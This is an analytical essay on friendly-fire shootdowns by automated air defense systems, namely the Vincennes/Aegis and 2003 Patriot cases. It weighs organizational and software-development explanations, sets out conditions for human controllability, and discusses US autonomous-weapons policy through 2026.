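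Individual error explains part of the *Vincennes* case. One officer on the ship suspected that the aircraft was an airliner, and the captain of *Sides* judged it harmless with less advanced equipment, so the available data didn't make the mistake inevitable. But the crew had earned an "outstanding" rating, the Navy's highest, in anti-aircraft warfare during nine months of training before deployment, according to a Defense Department source cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Probe Not Over, Reagan Says*. That training dealt mainly with attacks, so the rating probably measured how well the crew could fight off attackers, not how well it could recognize an airliner.

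The explanation is much weaker for Patriot, because different crews made similar errors within two weeks. The general who asked Hawley to study the losses suspected a "lack of vigilance" among operators. Hawley's team concluded that the operators' failings resulted from decisions that concept developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The team then watched a different unit test software that the Army had developed to correct the problems of 2003, and fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent".

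### Normal accidents and high-reliability organizations

In the normal accident theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984, a system is complex if its parts interact in ways that operators can't easily follow, and tightly coupled if one failure spreads before anyone can stop it. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explains why the combination is dangerous. Tightly coupled systems need central authority because small mishaps escalate quickly, but complex systems need decisions by people on the spot who understand them. No organization can fully meet both needs, so some accidents are unavoidable.

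Ding's example is a false alarm in 1979, when American warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack. Someone had inserted data from a training tape just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. Either event alone was manageable, but nobody could reasonably have predicted that they would coincide.

High reliability theory began with studies of organizations that seemed to escape this problem, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control centers. Researchers including Todd La Porte found that these organizations defer to experienced front-line operators, study their own failures, and move authority between the center and the front line as the situation requires. If an organization can shift authority this way, it has at least a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma.

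Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units had not been high-reliability organizations in 2003 and still were not. Operators left their positions before they became proficient, and few units maintained the "intelligent wariness" that high-reliability theory requires. Hawley quotes the Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 losses, which considered the crews too poorly trained to be trusted with such a deadly weapon.

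The theory also fits *Vincennes*. Ding cites a *Newsweek* investigation that described one of the ship's tactical officers as uncomfortable with computers. A colleague said the officer used his screen to stick notes on. The crew's response to the call of "possible COMAIR" is better evidence, because a crew that deferred to expertise would have asked the officer who made the call for his reasons.

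High reliability theory has two weaknesses here. First, many of the military operations its researchers studied took place outside combat, where safety competed with fewer other goals. In combat, a warship that waits for certainty may be hit. Second, with hindsight, an investigator can find inexperience and neglected warnings in almost any unit after an accident. A fair test would compare units that had accidents with similar units that did not. The second Patriot battery offers a small comparison of this kind. It had more time and reportedly held its fire on Nathan White's companion, which suggests that time can matter as much as an organization's habits.

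### The waterfall model and Ding's three pathways

Ding objects that people who apply either theory to military software usually start their analysis once a system is in service, so they leave out the contractors who write most of the software and the officials who buy it. He cites one study of military aviation that placed 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions in the stage when developers work out the basic concept.

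American military software has usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which each step ends before the next begins. Officials write detailed requirements, and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the system before the military puts it into service. Hawley calls this the "irreversible waterfall". Operators have little say until the final tests, when the system's main features are already fixed and program offices rarely have the time or money to change them.

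Ding argues that this leads to accidents in three ways:

1. Developers who seldom hear from operators build confusing interfaces. Hawley told Ding that an insect could have landed on one early Patriot interface and changed the settings. The Army fielded it because it had already spent the money.
2. Hazards go undiscovered because developers don't know how crews will use the system. In 1991, a Patriot at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in its software had grown during long continuous operation. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.
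3. Testers or crews find a fault when redesign has become too expensive, so the military fields the system with the fault still in it.

### The evidence on Aegis

The Navy chose the electronics company RCA as the main contractor for Aegis in 1969. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who joined the project in the mid-1970s, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with similar but older systems. He told Ding that he had wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and ended up "literally screaming" at his boss about it. RCA left the indicator out, so the officers on *Vincennes* had to remember one altitude and compare it with the next.

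Jaffe blamed the waterfall process. RCA sent the Navy a requirements document, and the Navy responded in a single meeting that lasted a few hours. The officers RCA dealt with were senior project managers who had not operated such systems.

This is good evidence that someone foresaw the problem, but Jaffe gave his account in 2023, knowing what had happened in 1988. He also acknowledged that his managers had some valid objections: the display had little space, more data might overload operators, and the width of the radar beam could make the calculation unreliable. Jaffe's idea came up early enough for RCA to adopt it, but he lacked support from experienced operators. A more flexible process that consulted the same senior officers might also have rejected the indicator.

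Ding's evidence on testing is less exposed to hindsight because it comes from interviews that Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office finished in March 1988, before the shootdown. Their report, published three weeks after it, found that RCA's test site, on land in New Jersey, couldn't fire missiles and that the version of Aegis tested there differed from the one in service. Simulated attacks came from a predictable area, and crews could tell that one was about to start when aircraft left the test range. Such tests could show whether Aegis could track and hit an attacker, but they were a poor way to learn whether a crew under pressure would mistake an airliner for one, because the crew already knew roughly what was coming.

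But every Aegis cruiser then in service came from the same development process, and only *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. Ding's theory can help explain why the crew's errors went uncorrected, but not why they occurred on that ship on that day.

### The evidence on Patriot

Ding traces the 2003 losses to at least 1985, when Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, won a contract to modernize the software. In 1983, the General Accounting Office had reported that the Army believed it had to proceed with production even though tests had found major problems.

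Ding's strongest evidence concerns the Tornado. Operational tests had already revealed the risk that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and the fault remained. This is very close to Ding's third pathway, but it doesn't quite meet his standard for evidence that supports only his theory, which requires a known fault that more training could not have addressed. The Army could have warned its crews without changing any software. Ding replies that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer.

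Hawley explains how the fault survived so many tests. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's classification errors but never checked whether they could. For 20 years, reviewers from MANPRINT, the Army's program for making sure that soldiers could use its equipment, examined Patriot's controls and symbols and gave operators questionnaires, much as they would have for a manually operated system. When tests did show that people were struggling, officials often called this a training problem that they could fix later, but they rarely did.

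This supports Ding's claim that the causes were old, but it raises a doubt about his remedy, because reviewers who ask the wrong questions may miss a hazard no matter how early they start.

Ding's evidence about IFF is weaker. He treats IFF as central to the Patriot losses and describes the technology as Raytheon's. However, many types of aircraft and air defense systems used Mode 4 IFF, and the most likely fault in the Tornado case was a loss of power in the aircraft. Neither fact is much evidence of how Raytheon developed Patriot's software.

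### The Kabul airlift as a comparison

Ding contrasts these failures with a case of good software development, the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US military and its allies flew out more than 120,000 people. The US Air Force planned 2,627 flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house software unit, which develops programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. The tool began to fail as the number of flights grew beyond what it could handle. Within 12 hours, the developers had made several repairs, guided by liaison officers who were in touch with the users.

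The case shows that close contact with users can speed up repairs. It is weak evidence about shootdowns, as Ding partly concedes. It covers one 17-day operation, and the tool scheduled flights and did not control weapons. An error would likely have sent up an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it. Planners can work around a faulty schedule for half a day, whereas the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute. Ding also doubts that continuous software releases would suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

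### What Hawley foresaw

After the 2003 losses, Hawley gave his unpublished 1992 paper on automated air defense to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later, one of the inquiry's senior technical specialists told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. The fratricides had not surprised Hawley, who called them "incidents waiting to happen" once the Army had begun using automatic mode without preparing its crews for it.

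The published version of the paper, *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), cannot confirm this. It discusses the fratricides of 2003 and cites research from 2004, so Hawley, Mares and Giammanco had clearly revised the text. The closest surviving evidence from the time is a report on work that Hawley did between October 1992 and September 1993.

Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, warned that badly designed automation could cause "catastrophic system failure", most visibly during critical events. Operators with little to do would lose track of the situation and be slow to step in. In systems with several levels of automation, they could easily forget which mode the system was in, as the battalion's tactical director may have done before the F/A-18 was lost. Hawley also doubted that people who mechanically pressed keys in response to a machine's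 decisions were really in control.

The 1994 report does not mention fratricide, false tracks or aircraft that a computer mistakes for missiles. Hawley did not tell the Army in it to avoid automatic mode. He was just as critical of semi-automatic mode, and wanted to study a more flexible system in which operators could choose which tasks to hand to the computer. The surviving evidence shows that he predicted how people would fail, but not that he predicted how the computer would. The 1992 paper may have been more specific.

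### Whether an accident can be both foreseeable and normal

Hawley nevertheless describes the Patriot fratricides as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. He places Patriot in a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation. People must still step in at critical moments, but supervising a machine leaves them badly prepared to do so. As long as a system stays in that middle ground, some combination of events will eventually make it fail. He writes that specialists can predict the kinds of error very well, but not their timing or number.

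A calculation shows how both claims can be true. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a Patriot battery has a one-in-a-million chance of shooting down each friendly aircraft it observes. If 60 batteries had each seen every coalition flight, they would have made 2.46 million observations. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one shootdown would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,460,000, or about 91 percent. An analyst could therefore expect Patriot to shoot down a friendly aircraft without being able to predict which one or when.

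Under a stricter definition, an accident is "normal" only if nobody could have anticipated how the faults would combine. Ding uses this definition and concludes that the Dhahran failure was not normal, because specialists understood its cause and had a correction ready. The Tornado loss does not meet this definition either.

Hawley's claim that accidents were inevitable makes sense if it means they were inevitable while Patriot, its crews and its procedures stayed as they were. He doesn't believe the Army would have lost those aircraft whatever it did, since he had urged it to be cautious with automatic mode and later recommended better training and earlier testing with users. Read this way, he and Ding disagree mostly about the word "normal".

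### The phrase "performed as designed"

Admiral Crowe wrote in his review for the US Department of Defense that Aegis "performed as designed". The phrase means that the equipment met its written requirements, whether or not those requirements were good. Ding calls this a narrow definition of software failure because it excludes a display that meets every specification but still confuses its users.

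Investigators have good reason to ask whether equipment worked to specification. If the Aegis radar or computers had malfunctioned, every other ship that carried them might have been in danger. Investigators could use the recordings to check for a malfunction.

They may also stop there for less admirable reasons. Ding interviewed C. W. Johnson, who wrote a handbook on military accidents, and writes that the officers who staff boards of inquiry tend to avoid questions of design because they don't want to implicate senior procurement officials. By his count, the *Vincennes* report refers to Rogers more than 70 times in 153 pages and never mentions RCA. In 1988, a congressional aide told the Los Angeles Times that the leaked findings seemed to leave both the captain and Aegis blameless, and that some armed services committee members were skeptical. None of this proves that the investigators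 set out to protect Aegis.

Crowe evidently believed that Aegis had worked as designed, but also that the Navy should change the design. In the same part of his review, he recommended more "human engineering" of the displays, meaning work to fit them to their users. He and Carlucci had visited a mock-up of Aegis, and he thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He wanted the most important data on the large screens, and suggested that the Navy consider showing there whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending", much as Jaffe had proposed more than a decade before.

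Quoted alone, the phrase encourages people to blame the operators because the machine did not fail, when the requirements may have been wrong. Patriot illustrates this mistake better than Aegis does. The computer correctly applied its criteria for anti-radiation missiles to the Tornado, and in Hawley's account of the F/A-18, automatic mode fired as soon as a launcher was ready, as it should have. Patriot could have performed as designed on both nights and still have been unsafe to use around many friendly aircraft.

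### The best explanation for each case

High reliability theory fits the *Vincennes* case best. Individuals made the first errors, but the crew's way of working left them uncorrected: an inexperienced officer held the main air defense post, senior officers repeated reports without checking them, and nobody followed up the one correct suggestion. Ding's theory adds a good explanation of why the false altitudes were hard to notice, but it explains less about the F-14 label or the order to treat every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy. If Crowe was right that the altitude reports made little difference, Ding's theory explains a fault that did not decide the outcome.

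Ding's theory best explains the Tornado accident. Tests had exposed the danger, and tighter criteria would probably have prevented the computer from classifying the aircraft as a missile. Warning crews would have been easier, and the Army's failure to do so was an organizational fault. But even a crew that knew of the problem would have had only a minute to act.

The best explanation for the F/A-18 loss depends on which account of that night is right. If the computer mislabeled White's aircraft and the command center meant to fire, as US Central Command reported, the loss has the same explanation as the Tornado's. If Hawley is right, it comes closest of the three to a normal accident. Soldiers had seen false tracks before the war, and the Army knew how automatic mode worked. Commanders then put launchers on standby to prevent another fratricide. In Hawley's account, because of that precaution,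 an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire.

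## Controllability and what militaries changed to get it

Controllability is the degree to which people can foresee, check and stop what a weapon system does in the time available. A crew has it only if four conditions hold together:

1. The operator can predict what the system will do in its present mode.
2. The operator can see the evidence behind the system's output.
3. The operator has time to check that evidence.
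4. The operator has options between full automation and none.

The crews in 1988 and 2003 lacked different things they needed to control their systems. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 loss, the tactical director did not foresee that readying the launchers would fire them. The officers on *Vincennes* had no display that showed whether the airliner was climbing. The battery that fired on the Tornado had about a minute and little training in how to question its computer's output.

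Reliability is different from controllability. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI, defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. A Patriot in automatic mode that fires every time a launcher becomes ready meets this definition, even if its crew can't control it because they have forgotten it is in that mode. An old gun that often jams is unreliable, but it is still controllable if it fires only when someone pulls the trigger.

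The same order defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The definition doesn't mention prediction or time. An operator who notices an error two seconds before impact is able to monitor the outcome but may not have time to correct it.

### Positive human control and decision leverage points

Having a person at the console doesn't guarantee any of the four conditions. According to Hawley, automated air defense systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. The requirement had little influence on how the systems were built or used, because officials could say they met it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station."

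The late-1980s law that he cites as a precedent shows the difficulty. It barred the government from developing certain defenses against long-range missiles that could open fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority." The law concerned missiles early in their flight, which Patriot does not engage. Even if it had applied to Patriot, the crew that fired on the Tornado would have complied, because approving a shot at a mislabeled aircraft is an affirmative human decision.

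Patriot's automatic mode lacks what Hawley calls "decision leverage points", where operators can influence the computer's logic. With more of them, a crew might let the computer engage ballistic missiles freely but require approval for anything it labels an anti-radiation missile, or hold fire on a single doubtful track for 10 more seconds. These hypothetical examples illustrate the fourth condition.

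More human involvement isn't always better. Hawley also describes operators who trust the automation too little and restrict it so much that a mass missile attack overwhelms them. Leverage points are useful when a person has information the computer lacks, such as the route of a returning aircraft, but much less useful in the final seconds of a missile interception.

### A time budget

Suppose an aircraft is approaching a ship at six nautical miles a minute, and the captain wants to destroy it, if it is hostile, before it comes within 10 miles. From 20 miles away, the aircraft would reach that limit in 100 seconds. On *Vincennes*, 38 seconds passed between the turning of the firing key and the first hit, so a similar ship would have 62 seconds to check the aircraft's identity and decide whether to fire.

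| Step | Time used (seconds) | Time left (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is at 20 miles | – | 100 |
| Launch delay and missile flight | 38 | 62 |
| Two altitude readings, far enough apart to show a climb | 16 | 46 |
| A new IFF challenge, matched to the right track | 5 | 41 |
| One radio warning and a pause for the answer | 20 | 21 |
| A question to another ship | 15 | 6 |

The times for the last three checks are assumptions. The 16 seconds for the altitude readings is based on Flight 655's climb. In the minute before Rogers turned the key, the airliner rose about 1,140 feet, or 19 feet a second, so two readings 16 seconds apart would have differed by about 300 feet. An officer could easily have missed that change during a gun battle. A display with an arrow for "climbing" would have let the officer check at a glance.

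Several people can make these checks at once, which saves time, but someone still has to collect the answers. On *Vincennes*, people would have had to report those answers over a crowded voice circuit.

Starting the checks earlier saves far more time. A crew that begins at 40 miles has 200 extra seconds. An officer called out "possible COMAIR" about three minutes before the key was turned, when the aircraft was about 29 miles away. That left enough time for every check in the table, even one after another. The crew was under severe time pressure by the end partly because nobody had started checking when the doubt was first raised.

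The crew that shot down the Tornado had less time, about one minute to decide according to the Ministry of Defence. An article on the accident in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, puts three minutes between the computer's classification and the destruction of the aircraft. Launch and missile flight account for part of the two-minute difference, but probably not all of it. If the crew had some of that extra time to decide, waiting for the computer to reclassify the track was more realistic than the ministry's figure suggests.

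### Changes after 1988

The official reviews of the *Vincennes* shootdown produced proposals on displays, identification and stress. Admiral Crowe suggested that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing, which would have helped with the second and third conditions. His suggestion isn't evidence that ships received such a display.

Another remedy, which needed no new equipment, was to correct the guidance that labeled every track from Iran an assumed enemy. With a neutral label, anyone who thought the aircraft was hostile would have had to prove it.

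Fogarty's recommendation to study how stress affects the crews of modern warships had the best-documented result, a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), sponsored by the Office of Naval Research. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, who describe a trainer that came out of it, write that the program began as a result of the incidents involving *Vincennes* and *Stark*. This is direct evidence that the *Vincennes* incident influenced the program, though it was not the only cause. *Stark* had made the opposite mistake, failing to stop a real attack. A program that responded to both incidents had to improve crews' judgment, because making them slower to fire would have helped only with the mistake *Vincennes* made.

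TADMUS researchers tested teams in a laboratory whose six consoles imitated part of an Aegis cruiser's combat information center. They also built a prototype decision support system, a set of displays meant to help officers judge a situation. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) explains that the researchers based the displays on two ways experienced people reason: matching a situation to a familiar pattern (recognition-primed reasoning) and building a story that accounts for the evidence (explanation-based reasoning).

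Both kinds of reasoning can go wrong in the way the Navy's medical advisers suspected in 1988. An officer may recognize the wrong pattern, or build a story of an attack and overlook whatever doesn't fit. Showing the evidence together on one display makes it easier to notice contradictions, such as a supposed attacker that is climbing and replying with a civilian code.

Before testing the prototype, Morrison and colleagues measured how officers performed without it. The scenarios were intense peacekeeping operations close to shore, where a few possible attackers moved among many neutral aircraft, much as in the Gulf. They found that the systems then in use did not serve even experienced decision makers well. This supports Crowe's view that the displays needed work and counts against the idea that a more experienced crew would have been enough.

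In one experiment, training strategies significantly affected how well teams performed, but the level of stress had no conclusive effect. The stress result fits poorly with the program's founding idea that stress was the problem. However, it is weak evidence against that idea, because no laboratory can reproduce the fear of a crew that believes a fighter is about to attack it.

Budget cuts, smaller crews and more overseas operations then led the Navy to focus more on training aboard ship. The trainer that McCarthy and colleagues describe was interactive and self-paced, and taught both facts and procedures. Seven years into the program, Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* set out plans for its last phase, which would develop principles for combining training with decision support. Crews need both because they must learn to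 use a new display, and a display can't replace the habit of checking.

These experiments measured performance in simulated scenarios, so they can't show how much the chance of a real crew misidentifying an airliner fell. Such accidents are so rare that the change is almost impossible to measure.

### Restrictions on Patriot during the war

In 2003, commanders made the first changes within days. After the loss of the Tornado, they ordered launchers put on standby, which created a new but badly placed leverage point. The added delay helped meet the third condition, but the order made the first harder to meet, because the effect of readying a launcher now depended on a mode that people elsewhere in the battalion had to remember.

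After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire on their own. Hawley writes that the units could then engage, even in self-defense, only with specific approval from the Air Force's controlling authority. The earlier self-defense rules had permitted the shot at the Tornado. Similar restrictions on Patriot units were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

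Moving the decision to fire up the chain of command gives it to people who can see more of the airspace, but each request for permission takes time. According to Hawley, ballistic missile warnings often leave too little time for a request, so the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The restriction is also hard to reconcile with the 2017 joint doctrine, under which unit commanders always keep the right to defend their units. Hawley doesn't explain how crews were supposed to follow both.

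### Training and software after 2003

Hawley credits the Army with several lasting changes, and he thinks the most important may be its acceptance that Patriot is not always right. The Army also added oversight to the decisions that lead to a shot. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, along with lessons in how to query the computer's classifications.

These changes directly address the second condition, because a crew that can call up the evidence behind a computer's label does not have to accept the label on trust. But the Army did not substantially lengthen individual or unit training. It mostly added material to older courses, so Patriot crews had more to learn in about the same time. Hawley writes that the Army had received recommendations for new approaches to training but had not adopted them.

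He also blames routine reassignments for the crews' continuing lack of proficiency. In tests of later software, incidents like those of 2003 recurred, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced a situation outside their training.

People are there to handle exactly these situations. Hawley wants crews to practice on "tough cases" that teach them when to trust the computer and when to check it more closely. Simulators can help, but he warns that extreme situations are hard to reproduce and that routine practice doesn't develop the skills needed for them.

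By 2017, Hawley doubted that better training could fully solve the problem. He called reliable human supervision of a complex automated system in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation" and said he was no longer sure what training would be adequate. His recommendations are therefore best read as ways to reduce the risk. If he is right, an army that meets the first two conditions through training will still need to build the third and fourth into the machine.

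Hawley's list of changes omits tighter criteria for the computer to recognize anti-radiation missiles, the change that the British findings pointed to most clearly. The Army did develop new software after 2003. But adding people to check a classification does less for a crew with one minute than making the classification more accurate.

### The British response and IFF

The British board of inquiry could not order changes to an American weapon, so it sent its full report to the two American boards investigating the accident. The British board made 12 recommendations. The Ministry of Defence wrote in its May 2004 summary that these and further recommendations from the head of Strike Command were being implemented.

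The new IFF check after takeoff may have been the most useful change, because the old ground test could not detect a fault that appeared in the air. A crew that learned of the fault could have followed the procedures for a failed IFF. The check wouldn't catch a failure later in the mission, but the improved cockpit warning might.

The accident certainly influenced these measures, because they came from the inquiry into it. The evidence that the shootdowns led NATO to switch from Mode 4 to Mode 5 is weaker. The switch came 17 years after the war, and Mode 4 had also performed poorly in training exercises, so the alliance had reason to replace it even without the shootdowns.

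The article in The Cove applies lessons from the Tornado accident to NASAMS, a ground-based air defense system that the Australian Army was preparing to introduce. It recommends matching the computer's classification criteria to the known threat, checking IFF before each mission, and tightening the rules for firing when a battery is cut off from the wider air picture. The battery in Kuwait had permission to engage anything it identified as hostile, though it lacked the communications to identify aircraft well.

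The article also suggests that air defense follow something like the career model of Australian army aviation. Soldiers need several years in similar jobs to learn when to reject a system's recommendation, but armies usually promote people by moving them between varied posts. These proposals come from one officer, so they show that the accident influenced professional thinking but not that it changed Australian policy.

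### How Aegis and Patriot crews use automation

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote the preface to Hawley's paper, has compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita made the same comparison in a paper on automation bias from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Both found that the Navy kept people more closely involved, although Aegis can also fire automatically.

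Scharre describes how Aegis crews write rules, called doctrine statements, that specify which kinds of track the system may engage and how much human approval it needs. A captain can prepare different rules for different situations and turn them on or off, which gives the crew options between full automation and none. People who have written and tested the rules should also find it easier to predict what the system will do. The Army, by contrast, had made automatic engagement Patriot's default.

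The comparison favors the Navy's approach, but it isn't a controlled test. Patriot crews in 2003 were mainly waiting for ballistic missiles, which leave less time for human decisions than most threats to a ship. A ship also carries a larger crew and more of its own sensors. Even a carefully written rule depends on how the computer defines the targets it covers. If an Aegis crew allowed automatic fire at anti-radiation missiles, and the computer defined them as broadly as Patriot's did, a friendly aircraft could meet the definition.

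Close human involvement has its own risks, as the *Vincennes* case shows. In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2012 version of *DoDD 3000.09* already required that such weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is the directive's best-known phrase. The department issued a revised version in January 2023.

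The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may first find, identify and rank potential targets. By these definitions, Patriot's automatic mode is autonomous and its semi-automatic mode is semi-autonomous.

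The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) mainly aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets of American military operations. The loss of Nathan White's F/A-18 clearly qualifies. The shootdown of Flight 655 is harder to classify because Rogers intended to hit the aircraft he fired at. It qualifies if the definition refers to what the target actually was, but not if it refers to the track he chose.

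The directive's definition of failure is broader than the one behind the phrase "performed as designed" in 1988. Its listed causes include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, as well as malfunctions and coding errors. An investigator who used this definition could not stop after finding that the equipment had met its specifications. Under the directive, reducing failures means bringing unintended engagements down to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, but it gives no figure for that level.

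Several of its provisions match the four conditions of controllability.

| Condition | Provision in the 2023 directive | Problem in 1988 or 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the system's actions | The interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs | The order to ready the launchers before the F/A-18 was lost |
| Seeing the evidence | Relevant personnel must be able to understand and audit the system's technologies and data sources | The Tornado's unexplained label as a missile |
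| Time to check | A system that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or ask the operator | The Tornado crew's one minute |
| Intermediate options | Operators must have clear procedures to turn functions on and off | Patriot's all-or-none automatic mode |

The provision on time is the weakest match for what Hawley wanted. It prevents a weapon from searching for targets longer than its commander intended, but doesn't guarantee an operator a minimum time to check a classification. The provision on intermediate options also falls short, because a single switch for automatic mode could satisfy it.

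### The exemption for air defense

New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials must verify, among other things, that the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", a check that would have been useful for Patriot before 2003.

But the directive exempts operator-supervised autonomous systems that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment, not people. Aegis and Patriot appear to fit this description in their automatic modes. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, so a Patriot whose crew must approve each shot would not need the review.

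There are good reasons for the exemption. People can't direct every step of a defense against many ballistic missiles, and a long review could delay a system that troops need. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's rules on testing, training and displays, and the Department of Defense requires officials to document why a system is exempt. But the exemption covers the class of automated weapon with the best-documented record of killing friendly aircrew, so the safety of these weapons depends on ordinary acquisition procedures, the kind that let Patriot enter service with known classification faults.

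### Whether the shootdowns shaped the directive

The directive doesn't mention *Vincennes*, Patriot or any other past accident. Its emphasis on operators understanding what a machine will do closely fits the F/A-18 case, but specialists had written about mode confusion and excessive trust in automation long before 2003. The same rules could have come from research on airline cockpits.

The best evidence of a connection is indirect. Scharre held a leading role in Pentagon policy on autonomous systems from 2008 to 2013, and the first version of the policy appeared during those years. In his 2017 preface to Hawley's paper, he called the lessons of the Patriot shootdowns "vital for understanding the role of humans and automation in lethal systems". The preface shows that someone close to the policy took the accidents seriously, but not that they led to any particular sentence in it.

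The original policy listed many possible causes of failure. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organization that reported the policy's release in 2012, quoted causes including human error, communications problems, coding errors and cyberattacks. Apart from hostile acts such as cyberattacks, nearly every cause on the list has a parallel in one of the shootdowns. But the list is broad enough to cover most accidents, so these parallels are weak evidence that any particular shootdown inspired it.

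The link between the shootdowns and the 2023 revision is even weaker. The revision imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons, and an official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website, called it "a clarification, not a major change" to a policy that was due for an update after a decade. Breaking Defense, a defense news outlet, reported that the text grew from 15 to 24 pages, adding ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review, and a working group to help with the review process.

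The public evidence shows only that Directive 3000.09 came after the accidents and resembles a response to them. The evidence that the accidents led to TADMUS, the Air Force's restrictions and the British IFF checks is much stronger, because someone involved in each traced it to the accidents.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the order put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was due by 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it.

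The White House wanted both faster adoption of AI and systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These aims can conflict because testing for classification faults and training crews to recognize them both take time. In a letter about the revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. His first question was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

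Outsiders will find it hard to judge the answer. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive or which weapons have gone through its reviews.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" also remains undefined. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the United States explained that it had deliberately kept the phrase vague because the right level varies with the situation. This is reasonable, since a crew facing a missile salvo and a crew watching a slow aircraft need different amounts of control. But "positive human control" was just as flexible, and Hawley found that it changed very little.

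*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. The bill would require human operators to supervise autonomous weapons, with enough data to monitor them, a way to intervene or stop an engagement, and a fail-safe that allows manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and it was uncertain whether the Senate language would pass Congress.

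The Senate bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Patriot units had no such record in 2003 and did not tell one another about false tracks. A shared record could have given the crew that shot down the Tornado a reason to doubt what was on the screen, though they would still have had no more than a minute to decide. Liang also reports a proposal to cut two-thirds of the budget of the Pentagon office that would check whether weapons work as expected in realistic conditions.

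## The trade-off between shooting friends and missing attackers

A crew that waits for more evidence before firing is less likely to shoot down an ally or an airliner, but it also gives a real attacker more time. Air defense crews can therefore make two opposite errors. In a false alarm, the crew fires at something harmless, as in the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases. In a miss, it fails to fire at a real attacker. (An interceptor that flies wide of its target is a different kind of failure.)

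A crew or computer fires only when the evidence that an aircraft is hostile reaches a threshold. Attackers and harmless aircraft can look alike on a radar screen, since either may fly straight at a ship, speed up and ignore the radio. When they look alike, a stricter threshold spares more friends but lets more attackers through, and a looser one does the reverse. Better information can reduce both mistaken shootings and missed attackers because it makes friends and attackers easier to tell apart.

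### The attack on USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage F-1 fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in international waters in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The ship never fired a weapon. The timeline combines the Navy's investigation, released in censored form (U.S. Navy, 2018), with the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* (1988).

| Local time | Range (nautical miles) | Events |
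|---|---|---|
| 20:58 | 70 | *Stark*'s radar detects the aircraft |
| 21:02 | – | The officer in charge of the ship's weapons learns that it will pass within four miles; its radar locks on to the ship for several seconds |
| 21:03 | 43 | An operator asks to send a radio warning; the officer answers, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | 32.5 | The aircraft turns toward the ship, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | 22.5 | The aircraft fires its first missile; the officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
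| 21:08 | – | The crew sends two radio warnings; the aircraft fires again |
| 21:09 | – | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

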